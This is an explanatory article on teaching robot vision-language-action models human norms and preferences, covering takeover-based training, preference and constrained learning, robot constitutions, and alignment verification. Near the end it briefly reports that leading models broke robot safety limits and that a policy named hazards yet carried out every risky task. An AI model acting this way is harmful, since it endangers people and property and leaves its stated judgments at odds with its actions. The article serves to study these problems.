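A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on text and images. It outputs words, such as a description of a cup and a laptop in a photograph, but a robot arm needs numbers for how far to move, how to turn and whether to close the gripper. Poria, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe two ways to get those numbers.

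One way to get a language model to control a robot is to treat movements as words. Engineers divide the range of each kind of movement, such as left to right, into 256 bins. Each bin becomes a token, the unit of text that a language model predicts. OpenVLA reused the 256 least-used tokens in its language model's vocabulary for this. If 256 equal bins cover 10 centimetres, each is about 0.4 millimetres wide, which is accurate enough for handling a coffee cup. But the model has to produce the tokens one after another, so it can update the robot's movement only about three to five times a second.

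The other way is to attach a smaller network, called an action expert, which takes the large model's internal state as input and produces a short stretch of smooth movement all at once. Some developers train the model on movement tokens before adding the action expert, which makes training much faster.

Either way, the model learns to move from recordings, traditionally of people steering robots by remote control. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that each training example pairs what the cameras saw and the robot's state with what the operator did next. Training adjusts the model to maximise the average of

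log π(A | O, L, S)

Here A is the operator's actions, O is the camera images, L is the instruction and S is the earlier context. This is the copying of movements that Abbeel and Ng criticised, but with far more data and a model that can already recognise a laptop. The Open X-Embodiment collection contains over a million recorded attempts from about 70 datasets. Models trained on it still often fail in unfamiliar surroundings, and more data is expensive because every recording needs a robot and an operator. Potter contrasts this shortage of data with the roughly 300 trillion tokens of good text available to language-model developers.

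The formula contains no reward function and no features. If the operators kept cups away from laptops, that habit is spread across billions of parameters, along with their skill and their bad habits. No single number represents how much the laptop matters, so a teacher can't increase it. Telling the robot to avoid the laptop works only if training has connected instructions like that to the right movements.

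### Turning a takeover into training data

When a robot arm trained by copying drifts slightly off course, it reaches a situation that its teachers never recorded, makes a larger mistake there, and drifts further. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning from Interventions* that this well-known weakness can make the number of demonstrations needed grow with the square of the task's length, so a task ten times as long may need a hundred times as many.

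An earlier method, DAgger, reduced this to ten times as many labels. It let the robot act and then asked an expert what they would have done in every situation the robot had reached. This is tiring, and the expert can't feel the effects of their answers. A later version, HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), lets the person decide when to step in:

1. The arm carries the coffee with its current policy while the teacher watches.
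2. The cup drifts towards the laptop. The teacher takes the controls, steers around the laptop and hands control back.
3. The system saves what the cameras saw and what the teacher did during the takeover.
4. Engineers add this to the earlier demonstrations, retrain the policy and let the arm try again.

Spencer and colleagues also had the robot learn from the time when nobody intervened. Their method assumes that the robot's behaviour is good enough until the person takes over, that the situation just before a takeover is bad, and that the person's actions show how to recover. In driving experiments, a car needed about one minute of expert control to learn from scratch to avoid collisions.

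The assumption about silence doesn't always hold, because people let some failures pass, as they did in Wang and colleagues' study of pushes. "Good enough" is also a low standard. Someone who would like the cup a little lower probably won't put on a headset and take over to correct it. Takeovers therefore show what people won't tolerate, which makes them better suited to teaching norms than personal tastes.

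RLHF has no common equivalent of a takeover. A rater could rewrite the second half of a chatbot's answer, but usually picks the better of two finished answers.

### Learning from results

A robot that only copies human takeovers can't become much better than the person at the controls. Reinforcement learning removes this limit by also using the outcome of each attempt. HIL-SERL, a method from 2025, gives the robot a reward when it completes the task. The system keeps all actions, the robot's and the person's, in one store and also puts the person's actions in a second. Each round of training draws equally from both stores.

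A network called a critic learns to predict future reward, and the policy shifts towards actions that the critic scores highly. Suppose success is worth 1 point, and that value shrinks by 1% with each step the robot takes. Finishing in 100 steps is then worth 0.37 points, and finishing in 50 is worth 0.61. A clumsy takeover that succeeds still helps the policy learn, but training favours faster solutions.

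HIL-SERL trains a small network for one task. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, applies a similar idea to a whole VLA. Robots attempt a task, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and experts can take over to correct mistakes. A *value function* then learns to predict how much longer the robot needs to succeed. Comparing its predictions before and after a movement shows whether the movement helped.

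For example, suppose the value function predicts that the coffee arm needs 200 more steps. After the arm has moved for 50 steps, the prediction is 120 instead of the expected 150. The arm has saved 30 steps, so this movement has an advantage of +30. If the prediction had only fallen to 180, the advantage would have been −30. The system labels each movement as good or bad by its advantage and trains the VLA on all of them, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is in use, engineers set the label to "good". This way, the model can learn from bad movements without repeating them.

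On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

The value function measures only progress towards success, so a quick route over the laptop gets a good label unless the person judging the attempts counts it as a failure. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapted the method to humanoid robots in shops, offers some protection by labelling human corrections as good whatever the value function predicts. If a person took over and steered the robot slowly around the laptop, that detour would be labelled good, but the robot's own fast routes over the laptop might be too.

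### When the takeover is clumsy

Treating every correction as good makes sense only if people correct the robot well. *ROVE* (2026), by XPENG Robotics and three universities, tested this on a humanoid robot that wiped a whiteboard and put bread in a toaster. A supervisor paused the robot when they saw a failure coming. An operator with a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment then matched its pose as closely as possible and took over. Even highly skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the robot's hand back before making progress.

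HG-DAgger copied all of this. On both tasks, it did worse than a policy trained on the original demonstrations alone, and the robot often hesitated the way its operators had.

The researchers therefore split each takeover into an adjustment stage and a recovery stage. The robot loses 1 point at every step and 500 at the end of the adjustment, the same penalty as for a failed attempt. If the recovery takes 100 steps, the robot has about 100 points left to lose when the recovery begins. Fifty steps earlier, during the adjustment, it has about 650 left to lose. The value function thus learns to rate the robot's mistake and the operator's adjustment as bad and the recovery as good. It also gives more weight to outcomes better than it predicted, so one good recovery counts for more than several poor ones.

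Over three rounds of practice, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task. The final rates are imprecise because they come from only 20 trials (16 successes) and 30 trials (26 successes). The researchers measured human effort in attempts, not hours. The whiteboard task took 225 demonstrations and 232 further attempts, and the toaster task took 220 demonstrations and 270 attempts. In attempts that included takeovers, a person was in control for about a quarter of the time on the whiteboard task and less than 5% of the time on the toaster task.

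When the researchers moved the penalty to the start of the takeover, so that the fumbling counted as part of the recovery, success on the whiteboard task fell from 65% to 50% with everything else unchanged.

*ROVE* taught skills, but its penalty could also convey a norm. If someone took over whenever the cup passed above the laptop, the value function would learn to assign that position a low value, even if no engineer had defined a feature for it. However, *ROVE* gives more weight to attempts with good outcomes, which would be a risk here. If the supervisor missed a few passes over the laptop, those attempts would be fast and free of penalties, so they would count for more than the ones someone had stopped.

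### Trusting some parts of a correction more than others

A single correction can be precise in one direction and careless in another. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, leave the VLA unchanged and train a small network that adjusts each movement it proposes. Another network predicts how a person would have corrected the movement, and how much such corrections vary in each dimension. The adjusted movement should then keep this number small:

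ρ = average of ((robot's action − predicted human action) / σ)²

The average covers all the dimensions of the movement, and σ (sigma) is the predicted spread of people's corrections in each one. Suppose people who correct the coffee arm move the cup sideways by about the same distance, with a spread of 0.5 centimetres, but change its height by varying amounts, with a spread of 2 centimetres. If the robot differs from them by 1 centimetre sideways, that dimension contributes (1/0.5)² = 4. The same difference in height contributes (1/2)² = 0.25. The robot therefore has to match people's sideways corrections closely but can choose the height that works best.

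Zhao and colleagues found such differences in practice. When people corrected a robot arm that was plugging in a phone charger, their corrections varied about three times as much in one joint as in another. The team then compared the method with the original VLA and with RLT, another way of combining takeovers and reinforcement learning:

| Task | Original VLA | RLT | BEE | Steps under human control with BEE |
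|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% | 12% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% | 17% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% | 65% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% | 27% |

The success rates for the charger and the cloth measure only the final, delicate part of the task. RLT also reached 97% on the charger when it had three times as much practice. Simply copying the corrections with DAgger lowered success on the charger from 90% to 63%.

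Each real task used 90 attempts, 20 of which people recorded beforehand as corrections. The tasks last 30 to 60 seconds, so the 70 practice attempts at hanging up the snack took roughly 35 to 70 minutes of robot time. A person was in control for about 6 to 12 of those minutes but had to watch throughout. The VLA had already learned each task from 200 to 900 demonstrations, which would take 1.7 to 15 hours at the same speed, so corrections were a small part of the human effort.

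BEE also taught skills, and it could easily lead a robot to misread a preference. Merker and colleagues' robot responded to variation by asking the teacher, whereas a robot using BEE does whatever works. If the person correcting the arm cares about the cup's height but is busy saving the laptop, their corrections to the height will be inconsistent, and the robot will wrongly infer that any height is acceptable.

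### Giving most takeovers to a program

People get tired of watching robots practise, so *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the supervision to a learned agent. The agent can let the robot's policy continue, steer the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or run a task-specific program that uses the positions of the objects to reach, grip and retry. It learns which option leads to success, and receives a small penalty each time it helps. At regular intervals it has to leave the policy alone so that it can track how much the policy has improved. A human can still take over if something dangerous happens.

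The researchers built this on HIL-SERL, so they trained a small network for each task rather than a VLA. On five tasks with a real arm, including plugging in a USB stick and folding a towel, average success was 89.7%, compared with 83.7% for ordinary HIL-SERL. The share of steps under human control fell from 54% to 0.8%. Training took from 29 minutes for the USB stick to 131 minutes for moving a ring. For the ring, a person controlled 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. With HIL-SERL the share was 39%, or about 51 minutes if training took equally long.

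The robot still needed a lot of help. On average, a person or the automated options controlled it for 56% of the training steps. Without the task program, success fell to zero on the two tasks where the researchers tested this. Much of the human work had shifted from controlling the robot to writing that program.

This is a good tradeoff for teaching a skill, since anyone can agree on whether the USB stick is in the socket, but it removes most of the evidence about a person's preferences. A task program for carrying coffee specifies where the cup should end up but not how high its owner likes it carried, and someone who controls the arm for 24 seconds has little chance to show that.

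### Asking for the reason behind a takeover

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, get more from each takeover by asking the person to explain it. Someone might steer a mug away from a coffee machine and say that it was about to hit the machine. A vision-language model identifies the relevant objects, looks at how they moved before and during the takeover, and writes a *gated cost*:

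cost = gate × (correction + λ × task)

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures the problem, such as how close the mug is to the machine. The task term, weighted by λ, favours movements that still complete the task. For the coffee arm, the gate could be 1 whenever it is holding a full cup, and the correction term could rise as the cup approaches the laptop.

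The system then checks this explanation against the recordings. The cost must be higher before the takeover than during it, and high enough beforehand to trigger the correction. If the explanation fails either test on any takeover of the same kind, the vision-language model revises it. When the robot is working, the unchanged VLA proposes several movements, the system predicts where each would move the objects, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest cost.

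On three real tasks, with three to six corrections each, the robot completed 61% of the stages on average, compared with 35% for the next-best method. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, it succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections, while HG-DAgger succeeded 28% of the time. (The paper is inconsistent about whether HG-DAgger had the same number of corrections or three times as many.) The researchers also taught the robot to avoid a machine's steam handle with one correction. They then steered it towards the handle in ten new scenes, and it avoided the collision every time.

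This brings back something like the short list of weights, because an engineer can read, check and delete the cost function. The method also comes closer to teaching a norm than the other takeover methods do, because it records when a rule applies and carries the rule to new scenes. It could also store a personal preference, such as keeping the cup low, although the experiments concentrated on collisions, imprecise placement and lids that the robot failed to close. But the robot can only pick the best of the available movements, even if all of them pass over the laptop. The method also can't represent forces or properties that the cameras don't show, such as how hot the coffee is.

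### Preferences between whole runs

Chatbot developers can now train a language model directly on comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model first. One such method, SimPO, uses the model's own probabilities as the reward:

R(output) = (β / length) × log π(output)

loss = −log σ(R(better) − R(worse) − γ)

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve that the noisily rational model gives for a choice between two options. The number β sets the scale, and γ (gamma) is the margin by which the better output should win. Training reduces the loss by making the better output more likely relative to the worse one.

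Suppose the coffee arm can take a detour around the laptop or a direct route over it, and the person prefers the detour. The model gives the detour an average log probability of −1.2 per step and the direct route −1.0. With β at 2 and γ at 0.5, the value inside the brackets is −0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9, and the loss is 1.24. If training raises the detour's average to −0.9 and lowers the direct route's to −1.3, the value becomes 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the loss falls to 0.55.

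GRAPE, a robotics method from 2024, applies this kind of training to VLAs. The model produces several attempts, a scoring rule ranks them, and training favours the best over the worst. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella et al., 2026) uses a similar scheme for a robot that pushes blocks around a table. A vision-language model breaks a task into short instructions, such as moving a green circle near a green star, and a smaller VLA carries them out. A third network scores how well each instruction matches the movement that followed. The robot performed about as well as one trained entirely on human-written instructions, so the main benefit was that it needed fewer of them.

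The scoring network in that study had learned from people's descriptions of movements, not from which movements they liked, so the robot learned to describe accurately what it was doing. This skill is useful to a teacher, but it is neither a value nor a preference about motion. Training also changed only the part that writes instructions, which is still a language model. Amin and colleagues mention other work that used human preferences to improve how a VLA picks up and places objects.

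The formula is harder to apply to movements than to words. Many action experts use a technique called flow matching, and Amin and colleagues point out that it doesn't readily give the probability of a movement, which the loss requires. Each run also contains many actions. At 30 actions a second, a 15-second run has 450. If the cup is above the laptop for one second, only 30 of those actions are wrong, but the comparison lowers the probability of all 450.

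If people rank the routes, this training could teach a VLA how high its owner wants the cup held. But a comparison between two routes can't show that both are unacceptable.

### Limits and written rules

*Constrained* training can express that a route is unacceptable. Poria and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues (2025), known as SafeVLA, which uses reinforcement learning to constrain a VLA's actions while preserving its general performance. In constrained reinforcement learning, designers keep the reward for the task separate from a cost for unsafe behaviour, and set a limit on the cost. A common way to train the policy is to maximise

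reward − λ × (cost − limit)

and to raise λ for as long as the cost exceeds the limit. Suppose the direct route over the laptop has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, the detour has a reward of 8 and no cost, and the limit is 0. Once λ passes 2, the detour scores higher. If the coffee then becomes urgent and the direct route is worth 20, a fixed penalty of 3 would no longer be enough, since 17 is more than 8. Constrained training would keep raising λ until it passed 12 and the detour won again.

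This fixes one fault of the weighted sum, in which enough reward can outweigh any violation. But the limit usually applies to the average cost over many attempts. If designers set it at 0.01, the arm could still pass over the laptop once in every hundred trips. The constraint also shapes the policy only during training, so nothing guarantees that it will hold on an unfamiliar table. Designers also have to define the cost, so the robot learns their version of the norm.

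#### Robot constitutions

A designer can also write norms in plain language. Researchers at Google DeepMind call such a set of rules a *robot constitution*. They started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues (2025) had models generate constitutions and then amend them automatically. On their ASIMOV benchmark, amending one generated constitution raised the rate of agreement with the desired answers from 68.7% to 80.6%.

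A constitution is much better than demonstrations for teaching norms, because it can contain general rules that people can read and dispute. But the model still has to recognize when a rule applies, and Sun and colleagues found that chat-trained models often fail to act on norms they can state. About a fifth of the answers were still wrong after the amendments.

#### Using injury records

People seldom write down the norms of handling objects, but hospitals record the accidents. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses these records in ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark. The records come from NEISS, a US system that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year, each with a short account of the accident, a diagnosis and details about the patient. Generative models turned the reports into written scenarios and videos, which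 test whether a model recognises a danger and judges how serious it is. A third set of tests uses images to check whether a model obeys the limits of a particular robot, such as what its gripper can safely hold.

The injury records are useful because they include rare accidents that designers are unlikely to think of. But they cover only harm to people, so they would include a coffee burn but not a ruined laptop. A model can learn from them what hurts people, but it still has to weigh that information correctly when it acts.

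*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after they go into use, reports that every leading model in the original tests broke the robot's limits at least 30% of the time. Those models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which their makers have since replaced.

In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Hansen and Xu of Google describe a model that plans a robot's steps and leaves the movements to a VLA. They report that it beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and let it resume only once the area was clear. Google also introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model enforces safety limits while directing a VLA and whether it asks a person when something is unclear.

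The model's timing is less reassuring. When it had to find the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. In that time, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second would travel 24 centimetres, which could take a cup from the edge of a laptop to the middle of its keyboard. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the document that sets out the model's permitted uses, forbids safety-critical work in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. A strict reading might rule out carrying coffee past a laptop, since a spill could damage it.

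### Robots in people's homes

A robot that lives with someone has the best opportunity to learn that person's preferences, and such robots are now on sale. In July, Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that 1X planned to put its humanoid robot NEO in American homes by the end of the year, for $20,000 or $499 a month. At first, remote operators would control it for work it couldn't do alone, which raised privacy concerns. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described the robot as on sale but still controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

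VLA developers need data like operators' recordings, and a company could use them to train later versions of a robot. There is little public evidence so far of a home robot that learns its owner's preferences. Physical Intelligence's laundry-folding robot worked in a real home, but the published results cover how quickly and reliably it folded, not whether it folded clothes the way the residents liked.

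Learning from operators would also teach the robot their habits rather than the owner's preferences. An operator carrying coffee across a stranger's table knows to avoid the laptop, since that norm is widely shared. But they don't know that this owner likes the cup carried low, and they may carry it high because that is easier with a headset on. If the company pools recordings from many homes, the robot will learn how operators usually carry coffee. The owner would need a separate way to correct it, such as a push or a spoken comment, and the robot would have to remember that correction for this home only.

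## Checking what the robot has learned

Someone who has taught the coffee arm to go around a laptop will probably check the lesson by watching it carry another cup. Many different reward functions lead to the same detour, and some of them would send the cup over the laptop if the laptop were somewhere else, so seeing the detour again doesn't prove that the teaching worked.

### One path, two sets of weights

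Suppose the laptop is on the right side of the table and its owner is sitting behind it. The arm can pass on the left or on the right. Robot A has learned a weight of 1 on distance from the laptop and 0 on distance from the owner. Robot B has learned the reverse.

| Scene and route | Distance from laptop (A's reward) | Distance from owner (B's reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop on the right, arm passes left | 6 | 8 |
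| Laptop on the right, arm passes right | 2 | 3 |
| Laptop on the left, arm passes left | 1 | 8 |
| Laptop on the left, arm passes right | 7 | 3 |

At first both robots pass on the left, and running this scene more times would not reveal a difference between them. Then the owner plugs the laptop in at the left end of the table and sits back down in the same chair. Robot A now passes on the right, but Robot B still passes on the left, with the coffee almost on top of the laptop.

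*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same problem with three outcomes. A person likes A best and C least, but the robot has learned to like A best and B least. The robot chooses A whenever it can, but when A is unavailable it chooses C, the worst outcome for the person. Watching the robot can also make a correct reward function look wrong, because the robot may have learned the right reward function and then trained badly on it. For example, it may spill a cup because it lacks skill.

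### Measuring how close the robot came

In many experiments, researchers choose the true weights themselves, so they can compare the robot's learned weights with the true ones. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The angle is a better measure than the plain difference because doubling every weight doesn't change which route is best. But it doesn't show which errors change the robot's behavior. The cosine between the weights of robots A and B is 0, although the two robots behaved identically until the laptop moved.

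*Regret* measures behaviour instead. It is the true reward the robot loses by not taking the best route. In the first example of a weighted sum, the low detour was worth 23 and the short route 18.5, so a robot that took the short route would have a regret of 4.5.

*Normalised reward* puts the same comparison on a scale from 0 for the worst route to 1 for the best. If the worst route is worth 5, the short route scores (18.5 − 5) / (23 − 5) = 0.75. If the researchers also count a route that tips the cup over the keyboard and is worth −100, the short route's score rises to 0.96, even though the route hasn't changed. Both measures also cover only the scenes in which someone calculates them.

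None of these measures works when the objective belongs to a real person and nobody knows the weights. Users can give ratings without the true weights, but they can rate only what they have seen, so robots A and B would have earned the same ratings before the laptop moved. There is also nothing to check the ratings against. Baraka and colleagues give the example of an exoskeleton that should be comfortable to walk in, where no true comfort function exists.

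#### Comparing whole reward functions

Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions directly, without training a robot on either. The difficulty is that functions that look different can favour the same behaviour. For example, an engineer might give the arm a point for each step towards the person and take one away for each step back. The arm can't profit from going back and forth, so these extra points don't change which policy is best. The researchers' measure, called EPIC, first removes bonuses of this kind. It then calculates the correlation ρ (rho) between the two rewards over a broad range of possible movements:

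distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones, and a correlation of 0.92 gives a distance of 0.2. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the regret, even in surroundings the robot hasn't encountered, provided the range of movements covers what the robot will do there.

*STARC* (2023) defines worst-case regret differently and reports that EPIC doesn't limit it at all. It proposes measures that give both an upper and a lower limit, but they require knowing how the robot's actions change its surroundings. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains how to interpret their values. Two rewards rank policies in almost the same order when the value is near 0 and in almost the opposite order when it is near 1. Nearly all pairs of rewards have values close to 0.5.

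These distances still need a true reward to compare with, which Gleave and colleagues say is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing the rewards learned by several methods, because a large group of similar answers is more likely to be right. Agreement is weak evidence if every method used the same demonstrations, or a list of features that omits the laptop.

### A driving test for values

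A robot's owner needs to know only whether its weights lead to acceptable behaviour, not their exact values. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest set of questions that would settle this, and compare it to a driving test. They call a robot exactly aligned if, from any starting point, no other policy would score higher under the person's reward. A looser definition lets the robot fall short of the best policy by up to a small amount.

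Suppose the coffee arm has three routes, and the person's weights are −1 for each step and −5 for each step above the laptop:

| Route | Steps | Steps above the laptop | Worth to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 2 | −14 |
| Detour | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| Wide detour | 12 | 0 | −12 |

The robot's own weights are s for each step and l for each step above the laptop. The robot prefers the detour to the direct route if 8s > 4s + 2l, which means l < 2s. It prefers the detour to the wide detour if 8s > 12s, which means s < 0. Every robot that meets both conditions takes the detour, so the two questions "detour or direct?" and "detour or wide detour?" are enough.

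A robot with weights of −1 and −3 passes, although its weights differ from the person's. A robot with −1 and −1.5 fails the first question because it scores the direct route higher, at −7, than the detour, at −8. A robot with +1 and −5 fails the second because it prefers longer journeys. A robot with both weights at 0 also fails because it scores both routes equally.

Some questions are redundant. For example, if there were also a five-step route with two steps above the laptop, any robot that passed the first two questions would reject it too. In larger problems, Brown and colleagues use linear programming to find and remove redundant questions.

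#### What the guarantee requires

The proof assumes that the robot always takes the best action under its own reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of features that the robot and the person share. The robot's answers must come from the same reward function that controls its arm, and the person must know the right answers.

Even then, the result applies only to the table as it was arranged in the test. Suppose someone moves the laptop so that the shortest detour takes 12 steps, while the direct route still takes four, two of them above the laptop. The person still prefers the detour, which they value at −12, to the direct route, which they value at −14. The robot with weights of −1 and −3 passed the test, and the cosine between its weights and the person's is 0.99. But it now values the detour at −12 and the direct route at −10, so it carries the coffee over the laptop.

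Brown and colleagues proved that two test environments can be enough to verify that a robot is approximately aligned in every environment with the same states and reward. However, the tester would have to be free to design both test environments and able to see the robot's entire policy in each.

They also proved that observing a robot's actions, however many, is not enough to establish exact alignment if its inner workings are unknown. The robot may behave well by chance during the observation. For example, an arm that takes the detour 99% of the time has a 37% chance of taking it in 100 consecutive runs.

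#### How the tests did

In a simulated island world, a robot had to reach a goal without walking into the water. Two questions were enough to verify any robot that met the assumptions. One checked that the robot would rather finish than keep walking on land, and the other that it would rather walk on land than in water. On random grids, tests based on weights or preferences made no mistakes, but tests that only checked the robot's actions in selected places sometimes passed a misaligned robot.

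In a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues then had to build the test from someone's answers to comparisons, without access to that person's weights. With computer-generated answers, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one needed only six of the original 100 questions.

When the researchers answered the questions themselves, accuracy peaked at 72%. They had aimed for about half the reward functions in this trial to be aligned, so guessing would have scored around 50%. They had no true reward to check against, so they counted a reward as aligned if the drive it produced looked reasonable. They describe this procedure as unjustified because it ignores situations that a sensible driver rarely gets into.

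The test is harder to apply to a vision-language-action model, which has no list of weights and whose actions may not match its statements. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a robot policy named the hazardous item in its first message in all 15 trials of risky tasks but refused none of the tasks.

### Counting failures on a real robot

If nobody can rely on the robot's answers, the alternative is to run it many times and count the failures. A run of successes proves less than people tend to expect. If the robot fails with probability p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

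p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) recommends this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has come to harm. The table below allows 45 seconds for each run of the coffee arm, including the reset.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still plausible | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15 minutes |
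| 50 | 5.8% | 38 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 37 hours 30 minutes |

After 300 perfect runs, the arm's failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. In an office where it carries ten cups a day, that would mean one accident every ten days on average. If the arm had failed once in the 300 runs, the rate could be as high as about 1.6%.

For rarer and more serious accidents, the test mileage required becomes impractical. Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need to drive millions or even billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

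The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the robot's later work. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that runs may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. Three hundred runs past a laptop in one spot provide almost no evidence about how the robot will behave when the laptop is somewhere else.

For a claim about new objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) counts objects rather than runs. If the arm passes ten different devices 30 times each without trouble, the sample size is 10, and the arm could still mishandle up to 26% of other devices.

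Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. If only spills count, an arm that carries a full cup of coffee over the laptop 300 times without spilling has a perfect record. The test then measures the arm's skill but not whether it has learned to avoid carrying drinks over laptops.

Comparing two teaching methods takes even more runs. According to *Physical AI*, telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 runs with each method, at the usual statistical standards. *RoboLab* (2026) puts the margin of error near a 50% success rate at about 30 percentage points either way with ten runs, and about 10 points with 100 runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies use only 20 to 40 runs. A small improvement measured over so few runs may be due to luck.

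### What simulation adds

Chatbot developers can test a new version on thousands of saved conversations, which are similar to those it will have in use. Roboticists can run that many tests only in a simulator, which is most useful for checks that depend on where the arm goes. Engineers could put the laptop in 1,000 places and look for routes that cross it, which would soon expose robot B. A simulator is less useful for predicting whether the coffee will spill.

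Badithela and colleagues use a small number of real tests to correct a large number of simulated ones. They repeat each real test in the simulator, measure the difference, and apply it to the rest:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) in the pairs

Suppose the arm succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. The engineers then do 60 more runs both in simulation and on the real table, and the arm succeeds in 85% of the simulated runs and 70% of the real ones. Subtracting this 15-point gap from 90% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 75%.

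How much this saves depends on how well simulated scores predict real ones. For a policy that picked up objects, the correlation between the two was 0.72, and the method gave the same precision with over 25% fewer real tests. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. But when the researchers left out the hardest of that policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulated scores apparently reflected the large difference between the hardest position and the others, but not the smaller differences among the rest. Engineers can't find out how well the scores correlate without running some of the real tests.

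Simulators are often better at ranking robots than at predicting how often they will succeed. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared five policies on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on a real robot. The simulator ranked all five correctly, but every policy scored higher in simulation than on the real robot. A manufacturer could use such a simulator to choose the better of two coffee-making arms, but not to promise a failure rate.

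The choice of simulator matters too. *SimFoundry* (2026) tested the same policies in its own simulator and in another. The average correlation with the policies' real performance was more than 0.59 higher in its own, though the other simulator improves if engineers first adapt the policies to it.

Some newer simulators are neural networks that generate video of what would happen next. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that scores in its simulator correlated strongly with real performance on four tasks, using starting positions like those in the simulator's training data. *RoboWorld* (2026) notes that the errors of such models can build up over long runs and bias the scores.

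### Did the robot follow the preference, or just finish the task?

Most robot benchmarks, real or simulated, count completed tasks. The ASIMOV benchmarks cover safety, but not whether the robot did the job the way a particular person likes. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, built a simulated benchmark that scores the two separately. It has 312 tasks and 37 preferences of three types:

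- Motion preferences concern the path, such as avoiding part of the table.
- Skill preferences concern how the robot performs one step, such as picking up a mug by its handle.
- User profiles describe the person and affect which object the robot should choose. For someone who likes to protect table surfaces, it should put the mug on a coaster.

Each attempt gets a satisfaction score of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, which counts only if the robot also completes the task. Li and colleagues tested six vision-language-action models. The best of them, π0.5, completed 97.6% of tasks when there was no preference to follow. They then fine-tuned it on demonstrations that followed the preferences:

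| Preference | Tasks completed before fine-tuning | Satisfaction before | Satisfaction after | Satisfaction after, in new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 85.4% | 43.4% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the robot could do almost every task with a motion or skill preference but largely ignored the preference. Fine-tuning fixed most of this problem in familiar scenes. (The paper also gives an overall satisfaction score of 37.9% before fine-tuning, which can't be an average of the three scores in the table.)

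The benchmark's new layouts serve the same purpose as moving the laptop. Overall satisfaction fell from 82.5% in familiar layouts to 28.4% in new ones, mainly because the robot completed only 37.5% of the tasks, down from 85.0%. Satisfaction divided by task success also fell, from 97% to 76%, so the robot followed the preference less closely even when it finished the task.

The robot learned preferences better from varied demonstrations. With 2,250 demonstrations, it did better with five layouts than with two. It also did better when the researchers included demonstrations that showed no preference, which may have helped it separate the preference from the scene.

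Teaching a robot preferences can damage its other abilities. When the researchers trained the model on ordinary tasks first and preferences second, its success on ordinary tasks was 52%. With the two kinds of training mixed, it was 91%, but success on tasks with motion preferences was 67%, compared with 90% for a model trained on preferences alone.

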